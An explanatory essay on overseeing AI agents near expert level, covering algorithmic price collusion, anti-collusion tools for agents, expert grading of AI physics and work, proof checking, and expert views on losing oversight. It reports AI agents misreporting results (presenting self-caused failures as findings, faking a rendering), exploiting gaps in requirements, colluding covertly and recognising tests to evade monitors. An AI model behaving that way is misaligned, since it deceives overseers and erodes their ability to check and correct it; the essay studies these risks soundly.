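The law deals more easily with firms that talk to each other. In 2025, the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up territory. But if two firms independently install software that learns to keep prices high, there may be no agreement between them. Clark and Ershov conclude that such conduct would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

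Economists explain that competition authorities look for communication between firms partly because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and partly because people's pricing rules are in their heads, where authorities can't inspect them. An algorithm's rules are in its code, so some economists propose banning particular pricing rules instead of relying on evidence of communication. This is more practical for a Q-learning program, whose strategy is a list of 225 responses, than for a language model, which has no such list. Even with complete lists, Calvano and colleagues struggled to describe the programs' strategies in general terms.

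Recent US cases mostly concern firms that use the same software. On 29 July 2026, a federal appeals court found it plausible that several Atlantic City casino hotels had broken antitrust law by using a program called Rainmaker. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that the hotels gave the program private data on prices and occupancy and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court did not treat algorithmic pricing as illegal in itself.

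The Justice Department is also pursuing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a court allowed state attorneys general to continue their own case. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning leaves open what a prosecutor could charge if separate models coordinated without sharing data.

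The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that Maryland has a ban in force and that 24 states are considering laws on algorithmic pricing. Some of these laws may concern charging different customers different prices, which involves no coordination between sellers. In Europe, *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that the Commission adopted guidelines in September 2026 under which shared pricing algorithms can help show that several firms jointly dominate a market. The guidelines cover conduct that shuts out competitors, so they do not directly address high prices reached without an agreement.

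### Applying anti-collusion tools to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. The tools differ in how much they require of an overseer.

| Tool | Version for AI agents | What the overseer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, fewer permissions, exclusion | Whether agents colluded, and which ones |
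| Leniency for informers | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Whether the report is true |
| Monitoring and audits | Activity logs, monitoring agents, random checks | What honest agents would have done |
| Market design | Simultaneous answers, limited information, changing partners, varied models | What contact the task requires |
| Governance | Independent monitoring teams, staged release, emergency shutdown | Whether a system is safe enough for the next stage |

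To sanction agents, an overseer usually has to understand their work well enough to tell collusion from an honest mistake, though sometimes this isn't necessary when the outcome is a simple number, such as a price. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between Q-learning algorithms. Penalising critics for finding fewer faults than average would be riskier, because it would encourage them to invent faults. Developers can also copy or slightly modify a penalised agent, which makes it unclear whether the penalty should still apply.

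Leniency works on human cartels because each member worries that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. An AI informer, like an AI critic, helps a weaker overseer only if the overseer can check its evidence. Rewards for informing can also encourage false reports, as with paid supervisors, and agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. An agent that learned to coordinate through training may not represent what it is doing as collusion, and so may have nothing to confess.

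One form of leniency requires no confession. The regulator promises the first seller that cuts its price compensation if the others retaliate. In theory, every seller then has a reason to cut first, and the regulator never has to pay. The regulator only needs to see the prices, but an overseer of research or software has no equally simple sign that an agent has stopped colluding.

Monitoring requires the most understanding because somebody has to decide whether the behaviour was suspicious, even if a computer records every message and chooses cases to audit at random. Repeating the task with the agents isolated, as in the test for correlated errors, can help with that decision.

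Market design requires the least understanding, since an overseer can hide agents' answers from one another, change their partners or delay information without following their reasoning. The results on re-pairing and unequal data suggest that such measures can work. However, they can hinder agents that need to communicate to complete a shared task, and agents might still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

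An overseer can apply some governance measures without understanding the agents' work, such as separating the team that trains agents from the team that monitors them, but needs reliable evidence to decide when to continue a staged release.

Some of these tools conflict. Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting communication can make it harder for agents to report collusion. Hiding agents' identities from one another prevents stable partnerships, but imposing sanctions requires knowing which agent did what, so the overseer should keep a private record of each agent's identity.

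## Observations of experts grading AI work at or above their own level

Most tools against collusion still require somebody to judge the agents' work. On some tasks, agents now perform as well as the experts who judge them. Researchers can therefore observe how well expert grading works there, instead of estimating it from games or deliberately weakened judges.

### Physicists checking calculations

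In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. A world expert in a problem's field could typically solve it in about a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50. Each agent attempted the full set once with web search and once without.

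| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. Astra was tested in a single run of 50 problems, so its true success rate could be as low as about 89%.

Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. Astra's one remaining failure was a problem that none of the agents solved, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution relied on stretching the wording of the question.

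Many of the experts had adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers, so they could rerun their own code with new settings. Anyone else would have to find the paper and reconstruct the calculation before changing it. This gave the experts an advantage that did not depend on being better physicists, but they still got some of the answers wrong.

This affects what a mark of "wrong" is worth. Let a be the share of problems the agent gets wrong and k the share the answer key gets wrong. Suppose their mistakes are independent and never identical. For every disagreement in which only the key is wrong, the number in which only the agent is wrong is

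a(1 − k) / [k(1 − a)].

If the expert's answer key is wrong on 10% of problems and the agent on 30%, only the agent is wrong in 73% of their disagreements. If the agent improves until it is wrong on 2%, that share falls to 15%, and only the key is wrong in 83%. In this simple model, a mark of "wrong" becomes misleading as soon as the agent is more accurate than the key, because the error is then more likely to be in the key than in the agent's answer.

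The physicists could correct their mistakes because a calculation is manageable to recheck once someone suspects a mistake. But they had a reason to recheck only where Astra disagreed with them. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, its answer would have been marked correct. Some experts had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely and the ground truth less independent.

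Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers. They rewrote questions that called for a formula so that the answer would be a number, to avoid relying on an AI judge to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. But *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, points out that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. An overseer who wants to reuse the agent's method, rather than just use the number, therefore has to read the derivation.

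### Marking that is worse than the model

Other physics benchmarks contain mistakes like those in *TheoPhysEval*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six widely used ones, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The physicists examined 308 apparent errors by the model GPT-5.6-Sol and attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grading procedure and only 19 to the model. They then repaired or removed the faulty questions and tested the model again.

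| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of the faults were trivial. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Other faults took a specialist to notice. A CritPt question about a model of magnetism had no single right answer because it left out a convention that changes the energy by a factor of four.

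The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones, so any question where the model and the answer key made the same mistake would have stayed in. But this can't explain most of the rise on CritPt, where the physicists worked out their own answers. Before they repaired any questions, the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 they audited.

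Anyone who trusted the original marks would have badly underestimated the model. Ansari and colleagues also warn about training on such marks, because a wrong answer key rewards the agent for repeating the key's mistake.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can check a proof without an answer key by having a computer verify every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person about 140 working years to read at a minute per line. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof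 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes further computer checks that confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version, which would still take a person about eight months to read.

Lean relies on a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive they are or whether several agents colluded. So a capability gap of any size does no harm at this stage, and the overseer doesn't need a rival debater or a critic. People have to trust the core program instead, and they can guard against bugs in it by running a second, independently written checker.

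They also have to check that the proof does not assume anything it shouldn't, which is quick because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. It is harder to decide whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, because every operation has to return some value. So one can prove in Lean that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. Every step of the proof is correct, but a reader who took the statement in its ordinary sense would believe something false.

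The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. A mathematician can check that statement and the definition of the function without reading any of the proof, and there is little in them to misread.

Readers have more to check in OpenAI's proof, from 26 October 2026, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A computer also checked the proof, but physicists have to judge whether its formal definitions match what they mean by a quantum theory, and by Yang–Mills theory instead of something simpler. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI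 had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a kind of problem that a proof checker cannot detect.

The human effort needed to oversee a formal proof therefore depends on the length and subtlety of the statement being proved, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. This helps greatly in mathematics but is harder to apply to other work. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is trivially in order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That missing condition is easy to think of for a sorting program, but the missing conditions for a hospital's record system are not, and an agent rewarded for satisfying the written requirements will exploit whatever they leave out.

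### Experts grading ordinary work

Most professional work has neither an answer key nor a formal statement. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. People mark the results by hand to the standard they expect of an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They call this "still a failed task" because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

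Some of the faults would have been easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it, and the grader had to know how the experiment worked to see that the length limit had caused the failures.

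Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. People could see these flaws, but the models were poor judges of them because they preferred their own output to better human work.

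Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work, and could increase it. Hand grading is slow, but replacing it with more capable AI graders may not remove this bias.

In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI agents' work on real freelance projects with work that a client had paid a professional to do. They judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. An evaluator's verdict can depend on what they examine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* mentions a rendering that GPT-5.5 had faked, which nobody could have caught without opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

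A good measurement makes grading much easier, even in research. In a test that Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents tried to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", but the claim does little harm when evaluators can measure the improvement themselves.

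### The argument that oversight weakens near expert level

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, co-written by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, considers research on whether AI systems are safe. In its hypothetical scenario, developers use each generation of agents to help estimate the probability that the next is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Such a chain resembles nested oversight, and each extra stage could add a chance of failure. The paper's main claim is that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

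The argument relies on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria on which experts agree, while fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is also systematically wrong, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected that mistake, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get the chance to correct the error.

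People make errors on such tasks too, but the paper gives four reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find.

The first is *optimisation pressure*, the process behind judge hacking. It leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice. It has the strongest experimental support, including Wen and colleagues' tests with human checkers, but it applies much less where the reward comes from a proof checker or a measurement.

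The second is that agents may make *alien mistakes*, which reviewers overlook because a person would not make them. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent tests another model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. The physics audit offers little support for this. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still usually got wrong after the corrections, and many of the mistakes look like a student's. In one case, the model correctly found three numbers but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In others, it overlooked a special case or applied a published result where it did not hold. But people managed to find these mistakes, so they are weak evidence about how many stranger ones went unnoticed.

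Third, the solution to a safety problem may depend on *arguments that no person can evaluate*. The Riemann proof shows that people can safely accept an argument too long for anyone to read if a computer can check it against a statement they understand, but nobody has such a statement for the claim "this system is not scheming".

The last reason is *correlation*. Errors shared by similar agents do the most damage when someone combines many results into one conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A conclusion that treats the papers as independent would then be far too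 confident, even if each paper stated its own uncertainty accurately.

*Automated alignment* argues that existing forms of debate and recursive evaluation probably don't solve this. These methods split a hard question into parts, but some of the parts will be fuzzy too, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper doesn't settle how often that is true in safety research. Most existing methods also lack a good way to combine correlated answers.

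### One threshold or many

The argument supports a gradual decline in oversight better than a sudden failure when agents reach expert level. Training rewards convincing errors however capable the agent is, and weak models can share mistakes as easily as strong ones. Only the third reason, that people cannot evaluate the agent's arguments, depends directly on the agent surpassing its overseers.

So far, oversight has tended to work better where AI is stronger. Agents match or exceed experts at calculations and proofs, where checking is most reliable, and remain below them at work that takes careful human grading. We would expect the reverse if a single threshold existed at expert level.

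| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI below experts | Inventing a training technique with a measurable benefit | Planning research, designing graphics |
| AI at or above experts | Physics calculations, formal proofs | No clear cases yet |

The lower right corner matters most for oversight, and the fact that it is empty should not reassure anyone. Developers can train agents most effectively on tasks whose results they can check, so agents will usually reach expert level on those tasks first. The evidence about oversight near expert level therefore comes from the tasks that are easiest to oversee. Experts may also be unable to tell when an agent has surpassed them. If an agent became better than experts at planning research, they would find fewer faults in its plans, but they would also find fewer if it had only become better at hiding them.

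Within a single job, AI models can do some tasks well and others poorly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, but the same model produced a cluttered result on a more open-ended graphic. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression of physics, though they acknowledge that they cannot quantify it. Agents there seem to lack taste in problems and struggle to switch to an easier version when the original proves too hard.

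Such weaknesses may also be getting harder to grade. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and wrote that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). That is one user's impression, but it fits Epoch's finding that models fell short in judgement and originality. Two competent graders may disagree about whether a research plan is original, even if either could point to an invented fact in seconds.

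*Automated alignment* proposes two ways to study the missing cases. One is essentially sandwiching, which works only while experts remain ahead of the AI. The other is to give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Those solutions provide the ground truth, so the test could still work with agents better than any available expert. The test would be slow to build and would favour questions that research can settle within a few years.

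### What experts on oversight expect

Overseers can also watch the agent work instead of relying on its finished product. An agent that fakes a rendering might mention the shortcut in its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a task. A client who knows nothing about 3D modelling could understand such a remark.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, the full May 2026 report on the UK AI Security Institute's 25 expert interviews, studied how long such methods will last. They expect methods that largely work today to lose their foundations unless developers act, and consider newer ones too immature to compensate. UK AISI counts more than twenty ways in which this could happen. The experts, who came from leading AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, disagreed on several important points:

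- Will developers adopt *latent reasoning*, in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state and writes nothing that people can read?
- Is it enough to monitor an agent's actions and block or undo the suspicious ones, or do developers also need strong evidence beforehand that the model means no harm?
- Do *honeypots*, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave before release, provide meaningful evidence?
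- If developers train a model to be honest or to reason openly, will it stay that way in real use?

Interviews cannot settle these disagreements about predictions, but they do suggest that oversight could fail for several reasons besides the agent's skill. Latent reasoning is a design choice, so a developer could lose the chain of thought even with a model no more capable than its predecessor. Honeypots become less useful as models learn to recognise tests. Monitoring actions depends more directly on the capability gap, because the monitor has to know which actions are harmful. The harm is obvious when an agent deletes a database, but it may not be when the agent makes a small change to a training program.

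UK AISI warns that these pressures could compound, and that some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties. A grader may realise that they can no longer follow an agent's work, but a monitor would see nothing wrong when reading a chain of thought that has stopped reflecting the model's real reasoning. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure and report such changes, and design new systems so that overseers keep the access they have now.
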